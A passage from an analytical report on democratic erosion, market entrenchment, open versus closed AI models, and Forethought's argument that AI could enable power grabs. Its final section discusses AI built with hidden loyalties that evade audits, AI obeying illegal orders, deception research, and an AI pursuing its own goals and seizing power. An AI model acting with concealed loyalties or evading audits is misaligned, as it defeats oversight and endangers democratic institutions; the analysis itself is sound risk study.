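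Even so, the fall in the American score is probably real. The dismissals and court cases are on the record, and slightly stricter scoring in one year would be unlikely to remove a quarter of a country's score. But the exact comparison of one year with four, eight and ten deserves little weight. The safer conclusion is that erosion in the United States was unusually fast, and that elected leaders elsewhere typically took four to ten years to do similar damage.

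### How often erosion is reversed

Nord and colleagues report that roughly 70% of the episodes of decline in the current worldwide wave have ended in a reversal, or "U-turn". Elections were often the turning point, and most reversals came around the end of the leader's first term. They name three things that seem to help: courts, legislatures and election authorities that still work; a united opposition backed by independent media and peaceful mass protest; and early action.

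That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because V-Dem counts a U-turn when a country's score begins to rise soon after a decline, even if the country doesn't return to democracy. V-Dem counted Tunisia as one for a while because it held elections again after Saied had suspended parliament, although most parties boycotted them. In 2025, V-Dem found 44 countries in decline and only ten in a U-turn.

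Of those ten, Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland reversed their decline before their democracies broke down, and Bolivia and Mauritius did so soon after a breakdown. Zambia also recovered, but its new government has since attacked the media and other freedoms, and V-Dem again classes the country as an autocracy, though a borderline one. Benin and Thailand have improved without becoming democracies. Ecuador and the Maldives dropped off the list because their scores had started to fall again.

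In Poland, some of the damage to the checks on power remained after the leaders changed. The Law and Justice party took office in November 2015. Within three weeks, parliament had chosen five new judges for the constitutional court, and the president had sworn in four of them during the night. A coalition under Donald Tusk replaced the party in December 2023 and quickly restored some media freedom, but Poland still scored below its 2015 level in 2025.

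The remaining obstacles are mostly legal. The judges appointed under the old government serve nine-year terms. Both presidents since 2023 have been allies of Law and Justice, and the coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override their vetoes. The government could ignore rulings by judges whose appointment it considers unlawful, but that would weaken the rule it wants to restore, that governments obey courts.

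Hungary has declined more than any other country on V-Dem's list, losing 0.45 points since 2009, and V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Yet on 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz, and Orbán conceded. Fidesz had written the election rules to favour the largest party. Those rules protected Orbán while Fidesz held that position, but in 2026 they helped Tisza win more than two-thirds of the seats.

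Magyar's two-thirds majority in the Hungarian parliament lets him amend the constitution, which Tusk cannot do in Poland. But Fidesz had appointed its people to long terms, including twelve years for constitutional judges and nine for the chief prosecutor. Removing them early would mean changing the constitution to get rid of inconvenient officials, much as Fidesz did. Leaving them in place would let them obstruct the new government for years. The election was free enough to change the government after 16 years, but by 2026 it was too late to restore the old court through a lawsuit, which might have saved it in 2011.

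## How long does it take a company to become hard to displace?

Companies usually need years to entrench themselves, and courts can take even longer to respond. Google already handled about 80% of American web searches in 2009, but no court ruled that it had illegally protected its monopoly until 2024. The US government lost its case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2025, largely because rivals had changed the market in the meantime. The market for AI models is younger and less settled. By September 2026, open models handled more than 70% of the traffic on two services that give developers access to many models, but closed models earned about three-quarters of the money.

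### Network effects and tipping

A product has a network effect if each additional user makes it more valuable to the others, as with telephones and messaging apps. Suppose that 1,000 people choose between two messaging services, A and B, and that each person gains $0.10 a month for every user they can reach. If each service has 500 users, both are worth about $50 a month to each user. If ten people happen to move from B to A, A is worth $51 and B $49. Others now have a reason to follow, and each move strengthens that reason. The market tips, and everyone ends up on A even though it was no better than B to begin with.

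Displacing A is then much harder than stopping it would have been. Suppose that a better newcomer has won 100 of the 1,000 users. The newcomer is worth $10 a month plus the value of its better features, against $90 for A, so a single user gains by moving only if those features are worth more than $80 a month. If everyone moved together, an improvement worth $1 would be enough. If the features are worth *Q* dollars a month, the newcomer starts to win without further help once its share of users passes

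1/2 − *Q*/200.

If its features are worth $20, it needs 40% of the users first. Like officers in a coup, customers who would all prefer a rival can stay where they are because each expects the others to stay.

Real markets tip less easily than this because people have different tastes, use several services at once and care mostly about reaching a few contacts. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and spread one campus at a time, so it only had to win over a group of friends to be useful to them. By 2009 it had more American visitors than MySpace, the previous leader.

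AI models have weak network effects of this kind, since a chatbot doesn't become more useful to one person because a neighbour uses it. Customers also use several models. Vercel runs a gateway that lets software teams send requests to many companies' models. In Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026), no model reached more than 19% of the teams in the three months to mid-November 2026. That is far from a tipped market, although nine of the ten models with the widest reach came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

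### Switching costs

A switching cost is whatever a customer has to spend, in money, time or risk, to change suppliers. Suppose that a company uses *Q* million tokens a month (a token is a word or part of one), plans *T* months ahead, and would have to spend *S* once to move to an open model. Let *p* be the open model's price per million tokens and *v* the extra value of the closed model, also per million tokens. The company stays with the closed model as long as that model's price is no higher than

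*p* + *v* + *S*/(*QT*).

In mid-2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Suppose the two kinds of model do a job equally well, moving takes $20,000 of engineers' time, and a company uses 1,000 million tokens a month and plans a year ahead. Moving saves it money only if the closed model costs more than $0.23 + $20,000/12,000, or about $1.90 per million tokens, so it stays. For a company that uses ten times as many tokens, the limit is about $0.40, so it should leave. Rapid progress can also keep customers where they are. If a company expects to change models again in three months, *T* is short and the move is less likely to pay off.

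*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what makes up *S* for AI: customers accumulate conversation histories, connect the model to their own software, set its permissions and write tests suited to its behavior. An open model can match the closed one on every benchmark without reducing any part of *S*. For a public body, the approvals may add more to *S* than the engineering does. The US House of Representatives took 27 months to adopt one assistant and would probably be reluctant to start again.

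On Vercel's gateway, by contrast, a team can change models by editing one line of code. Three in four of the teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026 changed at least a tenth of their model mix, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). But teams choose a gateway partly because it makes switching easy, so they are probably among the least locked-in customers.

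Long contracts could lock in the rest, but so far they seem not to have. Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, a payments company that tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 American businesses. He says that buyers have the leverage and that the labs offer discounts to win enterprise contracts, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

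### Defaults and data in the Google search case

In 2005, Google began sharing advertising revenue with Apple in return for being the default search engine in Apple's browser, meaning the one people get unless they choose another. It later made similar deals with phone makers, mobile networks and other browsers. In 2021, Google paid $26.3 billion for these deals. About half of American searches went through the browsers and devices they covered.

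Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had about 6% of American searches overall but about 80% on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. This gap exaggerates the power of defaults, because people who dislike Bing can avoid Edge. Hunt Allcott and four co-authors tested the effect of defaults in a field experiment with more than 2,000 people. When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. Users apparently stayed with Google mostly because they had not tried the alternative or did not bother to look for it.

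Use also produces data, such as clicks that show which results people wanted, and a search engine can use that data to improve later answers. Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Economists disagree about how much this protects Google. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case, treated the difference in scale as a serious barrier to rivals, but Allcott and his colleagues estimated that giving Microsoft Google's click data would change market shares only modestly.

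The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine. By then its share of American searches had grown from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90%. In his remedies decision on 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default positions. But he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

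The remedy thus came almost five years after the government's complaint and 16 years after Google reached 80%. During the case, chatbots became a new way to find information, and Mehta gave this considerable weight when he rejected the harsher remedies. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

### Rivals from outside the market: the Meta case

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, reviewed the Instagram deal in 2012 and let it proceed. In December 2020, the FTC sued to undo both purchases, arguing that Facebook had bought rivals to protect its monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and family.

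Waiting had made the remedy much harder. In 2012 the FTC would have had to block a merger between two companies, one with 13 employees. In 2020 it was asking a court to split up a company that had run both services together for years.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case on 18 November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, not just a decade earlier. By then, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends, and 7% of their time on Instagram. They mostly watched short videos from strangers, which they could also do on TikTok and YouTube. An economist working for Meta had paid people to use its apps less, and they spent much of the freed time on those two services. Once the judge counted TikTok as a competitor, the FTC's case failed. The FTC has appealed.

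TikTok could grow without winning over whole groups of friends because its algorithm chooses videos from everything on the service. It made Facebook's network of friends less important without building a better one. Meta remains enormous, partly because it copied TikTok's format. An incumbent can therefore lose control of a market and keep most of its users, and a large network does not guarantee that a company will stay dominant.

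Google took about 11 years from its founding to reach 80% of American searches, and Facebook took about five to pass MySpace. Two companies are a weak basis for an estimate, and both may have become hard to displace before those dates. Still, companies seem to take years to consolidate their position, while coups take hours or days.

### Computing capacity

Anyone can copy published weights in hours, but serving them to millions of people takes data centres full of chips. Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. Taboga also found that K3 was the slowest of six leading models, producing about 33 tokens a second compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5.

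Open models move some power from the companies that train models to those that own the machines, because customers can take the same weights to another host. Large cloud companies earn operating margins above 33% on open-weight tokens, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the biggest cloud companies, so they can profit whether open or closed models win. This is a limited improvement for someone worried about concentrated power, because there are few large hosts to choose from.

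### Who uses open models, and who gets paid

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, from May to September 2025. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue. Open models typically matched the performance of a leading closed model within three to six months, yet many customers kept paying for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open alternative. They estimated that moving this work to better open models would save customers $24.8 billion a year.

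The estimate uses data from a platform that handles just under 1% of the market, and it counts only prices and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may care about other things. The gap is wider on private tests, so some customers who appear to waste money may have noticed a real difference in quality.

Usage has since changed greatly. The later figures come from Vercel; Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Vercel's data; *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that uses OpenRouter's records; and Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, a Reuters report on a study by the consulting firm Capgemini.

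| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 20% | under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| Week of 13 April 2026 | OpenRouter | 48% | 15% | *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 9% | Vercel |
| September 2026 | OpenRouter | 72% | 27% | Marchandon |
| September 2026 | Vercel | over 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |

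Going by OpenRouter's September figures, an open token cost about a seventh as much as a closed one, which is consistent with Capgemini's estimate that open tokens are 87% cheaper.

Both services attract people who like to compare models, so open models probably have a smaller share elsewhere. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that on Databricks, a data platform for large companies, open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November 2026. Ramp's customers had moved much less. In July, 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026). None of these counts includes an open model that a company, court or newspaper runs on its own machines.

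Use of closed models has grown even as their share has fallen. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, while the number of tokens they processed rose almost fortyfold. Open models have mostly taken new work. Among American companies, AI spending even appears to be getting more concentrated. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of 400 executives in September 2026. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 69% of enterprise AI spending, up from 50% a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the survey relies on what buyers report.

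### Do cheap open models cap prices?

These numbers may mean that open models limit what the leaders can charge even when they win little revenue. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, applies the economic theory of contestable markets, in which a company with few or no rivals still behaves competitively if customers can easily leave or a new rival can easily enter. He argues that if the closed labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would move to open models, and that the labs know this. He compares open models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to charge less for old treatments and to earn their profits from new ones.

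The opposite reading is that an open model can match a closed one without displacing it. On this view, customers pay for the reliability, software, support and legal guarantees around a model, which don't come with downloaded weights. The steady premium that customers paid in 2025 supports this reading. So does *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, which found no strong link between price and use on OpenRouter.

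Vercel's data for July 2026 give some support to both. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, but it would hardly have changed if teams hadn't moved work to cheaper models. Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other labs, and it still took 65% of the spending on 30% of the tokens. There was no sign of a price cap for the most demanding work.

This had begun to change by the autumn. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open models to win much spending at higher prices, and open models' share of spending on Vercel rose from 9% to about 23% in two months. Among Ramp's customers, the average price per million tokens fell 21% in the month to October, while total AI spending rose only 1.65%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Kharazian had already blamed the earlier slowdown mainly on falling prices for frontier models. Before its November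 stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that customers might shift to cheaper models, including open ones.

Open models may not be the main cause, since the closed labs also compete hard with one another. In October 2025, 16.6% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. A year later, Anthropic had 44.8% and OpenAI's share was unchanged, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). So Anthropic, which also sells closed models, passed OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, at least among these businesses.

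The evidence fits a market with two levels. For routine work, open models limit what a closed lab can charge, and customers can and do leave. For the hardest work, the leading labs still charge a large premium, and open models probably limit prices for each task only once they become good enough at it, some months after the leaders. This competition restrains a company's profits more than its influence, because a few firms keep the most capable systems and the customers who need them most.

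The check also depends on someone continuing to release good open models. Alderson points out that Meta published no weights for its Muse Spark models, that Alibaba has offered some new models only through its own service, and that Moonshot AI added a condition to its licence for large commercial users. Supply is also concentrated. In Menlo's survey, Kimi models took 61% of American companies' spending on open models, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. Adding the squares of these market shares, as competition authorities do to measure concentration, gives at least 4,125. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

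Concentration matters less for open models than for closed ones, because Moonshot AI cannot withdraw the weights it has already published, though it can decide not to publish the next ones. Leadership among open models has also changed hands before. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as independent developers, and later Chinese companies, gained ground.

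### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices offer another test of whether an open model threatens the leading companies, because investors have money at stake. Taboga compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% in both cases, but the losses fell on different companies.

The stock market losses after R1's release fell mainly on chipmakers, and Nvidia's shares dropped 17%. DeepSeek had reported unusually low training costs and charged a small fraction of its rivals' prices, so investors apparently expected AI companies to need fewer chips. That worry proved wrong, at least for the next year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion in early 2026.

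After K3, Nvidia fell only 4.6%. The biggest falls were at two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu, which makes GLM (35.1%), and MiniMax (17.1%). Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, both still private, fell 5.0% and 1.8%. Large firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which develop open models but earn their money elsewhere, hardly moved. Taboga concludes that a new open model mainly threatens companies that sell a similar model and little else, while those with loyal customers, their own software and plenty of chips are better protected.

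The pattern is weak evidence that parity does not dislodge a leader. Taboga reports raw price changes and does not claim that the releases caused them. Both periods included company earnings reports, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures contracts were traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and may have had few buyers. K3 was also not especially cheap, since running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. R1 was very cheap, but the comparison has no market price for OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025. So neither episode shows how investors would value the closed labs if an open model matched them at a tenth of the price.

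*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) examines how interest rates on long-term US government bonds moved around 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose about as much around a typical open one. These changes did not differ meaningfully between strong and weak models, or between Chinese and other open ones. Investors may expect open and closed models to spread the gains from AI differently. But the sample is small, many of the periods studied around releases overlap, and the result could be a coincidence of timing. It also provides little evidence about which companies will stay on top.

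### Would AI rules protect the leaders?

A company can also become hard to displace because the law keeps rivals out. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that blocks new competitors greatly benefits each of a few incumbents and costs each consumer very little, so the incumbents lobby harder than consumers do. He noted that the American airline regulator had not approved any new major airline since its creation in 1938. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

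Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, refined the theory in 1976 by arguing that politicians also need consumers' votes, so they usually give an industry only part of what it wants. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in a 2013 book that researchers often infer capture from the fact that an industry benefited, although a rule can serve both the industry and the public. They would require evidence that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest. Capture can also end. Congress opened the airline market to competition in 1978 after 40 years of protection, although most of the large airlines had opposed the change.

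Critics of AI regulation make Stigler's argument about the leading labs. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. A licence has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take about 0.03% of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects to earn in 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. Developers of open models might be unable to comply at all if a rule required them to monitor users or shut a model down after release.

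Supporters reply that legislators can write rules that fall mostly on the leaders. Altman told the senators that a licensing system should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects below a certain level of capability. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed. Their opposition would be hard to explain if safety rules mainly helped incumbents. Stigler's theory might still apply, because an industry can capture policy by preventing rules as well as by writing them.

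A leading firm's support for a rule is poor evidence of the rule's effect. Better evidence is who must pay, whether the cost grows with the size of the firm, and whether an open developer could comply at all. By these criteria, California's law seems unlikely to do much to keep small rivals out, but requiring a licence for every powerful model might be a large barrier to them.

A ban on Chinese models would protect the American leaders most directly, because Menlo's survey found that American companies spend 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese models. Most of those customers would have to choose between closed models and American open ones, which are further behind the closed models than Chinese ones are. Yet Amodei doesn't support a ban, and OpenAI and Google signed the July letter. Taboga suggests a narrower rule that treats a Chinese company's online service differently from Chinese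 weights running on domestic machines, although users would still need to check the weights for hidden flaws.

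## Could advanced AI make a power grab faster or harder to notice?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued for Forethought in April 2025 that advanced AI could make a power grab both faster and harder to notice. They describe three ways it could help a small group take over a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him, a developer could hide a loyalty to itself in systems that other people use, or a few insiders could keep the strongest AI for themselves. In each case, the plotters would get around people who can now refuse to help, notice the plot or resist it. The argument is detailed, but most of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, and experiments bear on only parts of it.

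### The AI that the argument assumes

The researchers assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills that matter most for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say all three mechanisms need AI much more advanced than anything available in April 2025, and the first two also need governments or armies to use it widely. They note that many researchers and company leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, though others disagree.

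The number of AI copies matters as much as their skill. The researchers estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. The range is wide partly because they assume each copy would need about as much computing as a human brain, and estimates of that amount differ by a factor of 10,000. A copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American employee works about 1,800.

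Some of these skills have developed faster than others. Closed models made very large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Daniel Filan that recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. In one, AI wrote comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and as he remembered it, the results were close to those of the most persuasive humans. This is weak evidence, because he was speaking from memory and Filan expected the study never to be published. Davidson thought strategic planning would improve later than coding or mathematics. A program runs or fails within seconds, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, whereas a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

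### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A plotter needs officers to join a coup or stand aside, and a ruler then needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks every day. Any of them can refuse. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the US attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency.

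AI could remove this check. Forethought's researchers say an AI system has a "singular loyalty" if developers have trained it to follow one person's instructions even when they are illegal. They don't expect developers to build such systems by default, because lawyers, legislators and the public would press for systems that obey the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to demand that military AI obey him. Developers would also struggle to make a system obey only lawful orders, because it would need some way to decide what is lawful when a president and a court disagree. In a war or a disaster, governments might not debate these questions at all.

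Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military. But it has no rule about robot armies, and he couldn't be confident that the text forbids one that obeys only the president.

Advanced AI would speed up a power grab mainly by removing the stage at which followers can refuse. In Seoul in 2024, lawmakers could vote down martial law partly because soldiers didn't drag them out of the building. If the soldiers had been machines that followed every order, the lawmakers would not have had time to vote. A plotter wouldn't need to control all the machines either. Davidson suggests that 10% of a force would be enough if developers had designed the other 90% to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

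A country would have more warning before that night, though, because an army has to buy and deploy the machines first. The important struggle would take place during procurement, perhaps years earlier, and most people would see it as a technical dispute about equipment. Opponents who waited until tanks were in the streets would be too late to stop the takeover.

A power grab would also become harder to reverse. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many people were dissatisfied and stopped cooperating. A ruler with enough AI workers could ignore such resistance and eventually replace his own allies, who might otherwise overthrow him.

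History supports this argument's claim that refusals have restrained rulers, but its claim that governments will replace the people who might refuse is a prediction. Armies have taken some steps in that direction. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), many drones and other weapons can already engage targets fully automatically. Forethought's researchers add that existing military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators responsible for staying within the law. If armies removed the operators and changed nothing else, nobody would be left to refuse orders.

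### Loyalties that testers cannot see

A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Unlike a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that produces a few behaviours chosen in advance, it would pursue its real master's interests even in situations nobody had planned for. The researchers think a senior executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to create one. If AI systems did most of the company's development work, secretly loyal systems could pass their loyalty on to their successors without any human employee knowing.

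Inspection would fail as a check if testers couldn't find an AI system's hidden loyalty. An army can test what it buys, an auditor can examine it, and an engineer who sees something wrong can tell a newspaper, but only if the problem can be detected.

This would lengthen the hidden preparation and could shrink the open phase to hours. Let *H* be the hidden part of the consolidation time and *O* the part that outsiders can see, so that

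*C* = *H* + *O*.

The earlier condition, *L* + *A* < *s* + *C*, asks only whether defenders have a working open model before the power grab hardens. If *H* is two years and *O* is one day (both invented), they might pass that test easily, with a model that has been running for a year, and still lose, because they didn't know there was anything to stop. Unless they detect the preparation, they also need

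*R* < *O*,

where *R* is the time they take to recognise the power grab and respond. A better model can shorten *R*, but hardly to a few hours if a court or parliament has to act on what the model finds.

Experiments have tested this mechanism more directly than the other two, though only on a small scale. In April 2025 the researchers wrote that developers could already train AI to deceive users about its intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. They thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. They cite a 2025 experiment in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with narrow secret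 loyalties, which got past audits that rely only on a model's answers. No experiment has yet tested the broad, adaptable loyalty that Forethought fears.

These results suggest that access matters at least as much as an auditor's own AI. A downloaded open model could help an auditor read training records quickly, but the auditor would still need the company to hand them over.

### The strongest AI in a few hands

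If opposition parties, rival companies, newspapers and other branches of government all had AI as good as the plotters', they could still keep each other in check. The third mechanism removes this balance. Forethought's researchers expect fewer organisations to build frontier models as costs rise, and governments might merge the remaining projects for security. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test.

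Access could also narrow within a company. Many employees use the best internal models today because the company needs those employees to build the next ones. If AI took over the research, a few executives might be the only people with access. Outsiders might not know what those models could do, since as of April 2025 no law required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

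This concentration would add to the lag and give insiders time to prepare unseen. It could also speed up a gradual takeover by giving a leader better legal advice, propaganda and planning than his opponents have. Davidson describes such takeovers as long struggles with a lot of push and pull. In Venezuela, for instance, opponents removed Hugo Chávez from office in April 2002, but he was back within two days. A leader with consistently better planning might suffer fewer such setbacks.

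Davidson is less sure that this mechanism would be enough on its own. He thinks plotters with exclusive access would most obviously use it to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government. Without those systems, they would have to create their own weapons very quickly, which he admits depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI.

The developers' head start is well documented, but whether a lead of some months would decide a political struggle is debatable. Governments have always had more lawyers and intelligence officers than their opponents, and some have still lost elections and court cases.

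### Armies, private forces and erosion from office

The researchers describe several paths to power with different preconditions. The paths that use the state's own military AI all require the army to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. A plotter might then benefit from a command structure that gives one person too much control, a secret loyalty, or a large advantage in hacking.

A second path needs no such army, because a company or an official would build a separate force in secret. At present a private army takes many workers and a long time, so a government would notice and stop it. If AI could do both the design and the manufacturing, fewer people would be in a position to report it. A company might first build a large and perfectly legal industrial base, which a government would have trouble restraining quickly. (The US government's case against Google took almost five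 years to reach a remedy.)

This is the most speculative of the paths. Davidson says companies have rarely staged coups, with exceptions such as American fruit firms in poor countries. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to take power, which he says is because manufacturers don't control the soldiers and an army usually has several suppliers. Robots that replaced soldiers would weaken the first safeguard, and a single dominant AI developer would weaken the second.

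The third path is the kind of coup or erosion that already happens, with AI making it easier. Most governments have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour could let a leader watch more people, prosecute opponents for offences that officials normally ignore, and replace employees in bodies that are supposed to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. The researchers compare a government that taxes a few AI companies to one that lives on oil. Neither depends much on its citizens' prosperity, and oil-rich governments are often less accountable. Political scientists have studied this pattern for oil, but applying it to AI is an analogy.

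AI would probably shorten this path less than the other two. It can draft a new media law in minutes, but parliament still has to pass it, and elections still come every few years. El Salvador's new legislature removed the constitutional judges on its first day without advanced AI. Most of the delay for Viktor Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came from waiting for majorities, vacancies and referendums. But AI could help a leader win those majorities and do more with each one.

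AI could also change conventional coups. Forethought's researchers imagine officers who all rely on the same AI adviser, which tells them that a coup has already succeeded. This resembles announcing victory from a captured radio station, except that each officer gets the message privately. Naunihal Singh's reasoning suggests that it might work less well than a broadcast, unless officers knew that their colleagues were getting the same advice.

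Davidson thinks presidents and companies would each have advantages in a power grab. A company has the best AI from the start but must keep its plot secret. A president has to fight for control of AI but can do so openly and call it legitimate, so he has less to fear from discovery. Davidson worries most about countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have completed much of a power grab without AI.

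### Would slow institutions get in the way?

Military automation could be slow because armies take a long time to buy equipment and drones, unlike software, have to be manufactured. The researchers argue that competition between states will push armies to automate, and that a power grab would require automating only part of a force. They point out that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

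The Dahomey example shows that a small group can win if everyone else stands aside, but not that soldiers would stand aside for a few machines, particularly if they could see that no fellow officers were behind them. Hardware arrives slowly, which is a real safeguard against the military paths because it leaves years to argue about what an army buys. This delay gives little protection against erosion from office, which needs only software. The cost-cutting body DOGE was using AI within weeks of its creation.

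Davidson also notes that his picture of a robot army is simplified. A real one would consist of hundreds of different systems that interact in complicated ways. Contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign tampering. He finds it hopeful that a company might therefore be unable to keep hidden control over all of it.

### Would rivals and staff notice?

A secret loyalty built into an AI model would have to stay hidden for years. Davidson notes that someone could keep a copy of the model and examine it five years later with a better test. Whoever planted the loyalty would also have to hide the training records, and colleagues could study the model with their own tools. A cautious executive might decide the risk of exposure was too high, at least until AI became good enough to reassure him that the loyalty would stay hidden.

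Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a plot. Davidson replied that if the plotters had exclusive access, everyone else's AI would be worse. If a president had put loyal AI into the army, his opponents could have excellent AI and still be unable to install it on the army's robots. Their AI could analyse and recommend, but it would have no legal authority to act. An open model would therefore have its best chance to help earlier, while legislators were still deciding whom the machines should obey and could use it to examine the contracts.

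### Would the AI obey?

Developers can train AI to refuse illegal requests, which would hinder a plotter if the training worked. But companies also make versions that refuse less. OpenAI has said that it trains some research models to answer even when the answer would be unsafe. Whether an AI system refused a plotter would therefore depend on which version he could get, and the companies' executives are better placed than anyone to get one that refuses less.

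AI's unreliability might also deter a careful plotter. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy* argues that complex AI behaves unpredictably and can be hacked or manipulated, so armies relying on it would be harder to govern than well-trained human forces. But one of Forethought's paths requires weapons that are easy to hack, so the same weakness could help a different plotter.

Filan argued that a company that managed to give an AI system a hidden loyalty would have shown that AI can conceal its goals, and should then worry that the system was also concealing some from the company. He thought even a 5% chance of this should deter executives who already live comfortably. Davidson was not persuaded, because the company might have better tests than outside auditors and might already have accepted a similar risk by releasing the model. But he conceded that a plotter would want to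 spread its AI faster than competitors spread theirs, so a company that feared losing control of its AI would have a reason to hold back.

This kind of fear protects a country only if the plotters feel it. Davidson argues that if they wrongly trusted an AI system that was pursuing its own goals, the coup could still go ahead, and the new ruler would later lose power to the AI.

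## Would open models keep pace if AI sped up AI research?

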